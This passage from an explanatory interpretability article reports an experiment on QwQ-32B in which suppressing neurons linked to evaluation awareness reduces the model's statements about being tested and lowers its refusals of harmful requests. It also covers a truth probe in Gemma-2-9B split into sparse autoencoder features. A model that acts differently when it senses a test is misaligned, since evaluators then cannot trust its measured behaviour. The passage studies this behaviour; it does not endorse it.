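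Replacing the neurons lowered the probe's score, including on prompts where the model had not yet begun to reason. On those prompts, replacing 30,000 neurons lowered the score by 1.98 units, but replacing random neurons also lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the decrease could be a general effect of such a large intervention. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the rest as reduced awareness requires the probe to measure awareness correctly, which is the point at issue. They also did not intervene on the probe's direction, so the experiment doesn't show that behaviour depends on that direction.

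The intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. The loss of statements about testing cannot fully explain this decrease, because Feng and colleagues also found it on requests where the model did not mention a test either before or after the intervention. On those requests, replacing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for random neurons.

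They then repeated the intervention but kept the part of each layer's output along the refusal direction. Mentions of testing stayed rare, while refusals partly returned. By their estimate, the neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction explains 48 to 57 percent of the lost refusals, and the missing mentions of testing explain 4 to 10 percent. The remaining 39 to 47 percent may come from reduced unspoken awareness or from other changes inside the model. An intervention that suppresses signs of evaluation awareness can therefore change refusal for reasons unrelated to awareness, and a similar overlap could affect steering experiments.

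### A truth probe taken apart

Truth probes raise the same question about what a direction contains. A September 2026 preprint addressed it in Gemma-2-9B by dividing a truth probe into sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few dictionary vectors:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_K d_K

Here dⱼ is a feature and aⱼ its current strength. Ignoring the approximation error, the probe's score then splits into contributions from individual features:

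w·h ≈ a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + a_K(w·d_K)

A feature matters to the probe if it is often active and its vector overlaps with w. Whether it matters to the model is a separate question, which the preprint tested by removing features:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped (percent) |
|---|---|
| Shared by the probe and the model | 13 to 27 |
| Important only to the probe | 6 |
| Random | 1 |

A truth direction can therefore be causal as a whole even if much of what the probe reads has no effect on the model's output, as in the earlier network with a large idle coordinate. Removing each feature separately shows which ones affect the output.

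The results for Gemma fit this picture, although removing features that supposedly mattered only to the probe still flipped six times as many answers as removing random ones. Some of these features may slightly affect the model, or removing them may have disturbed it more because they were more active than the random features. When the shared features were removed, 73 to 87 percent of the answers stayed the same. Information about truth may have remained in other features, or in the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reproduce. The model may also have favoured many answers too strongly for them to flip, and counting flips would miss any drop in its confidence.
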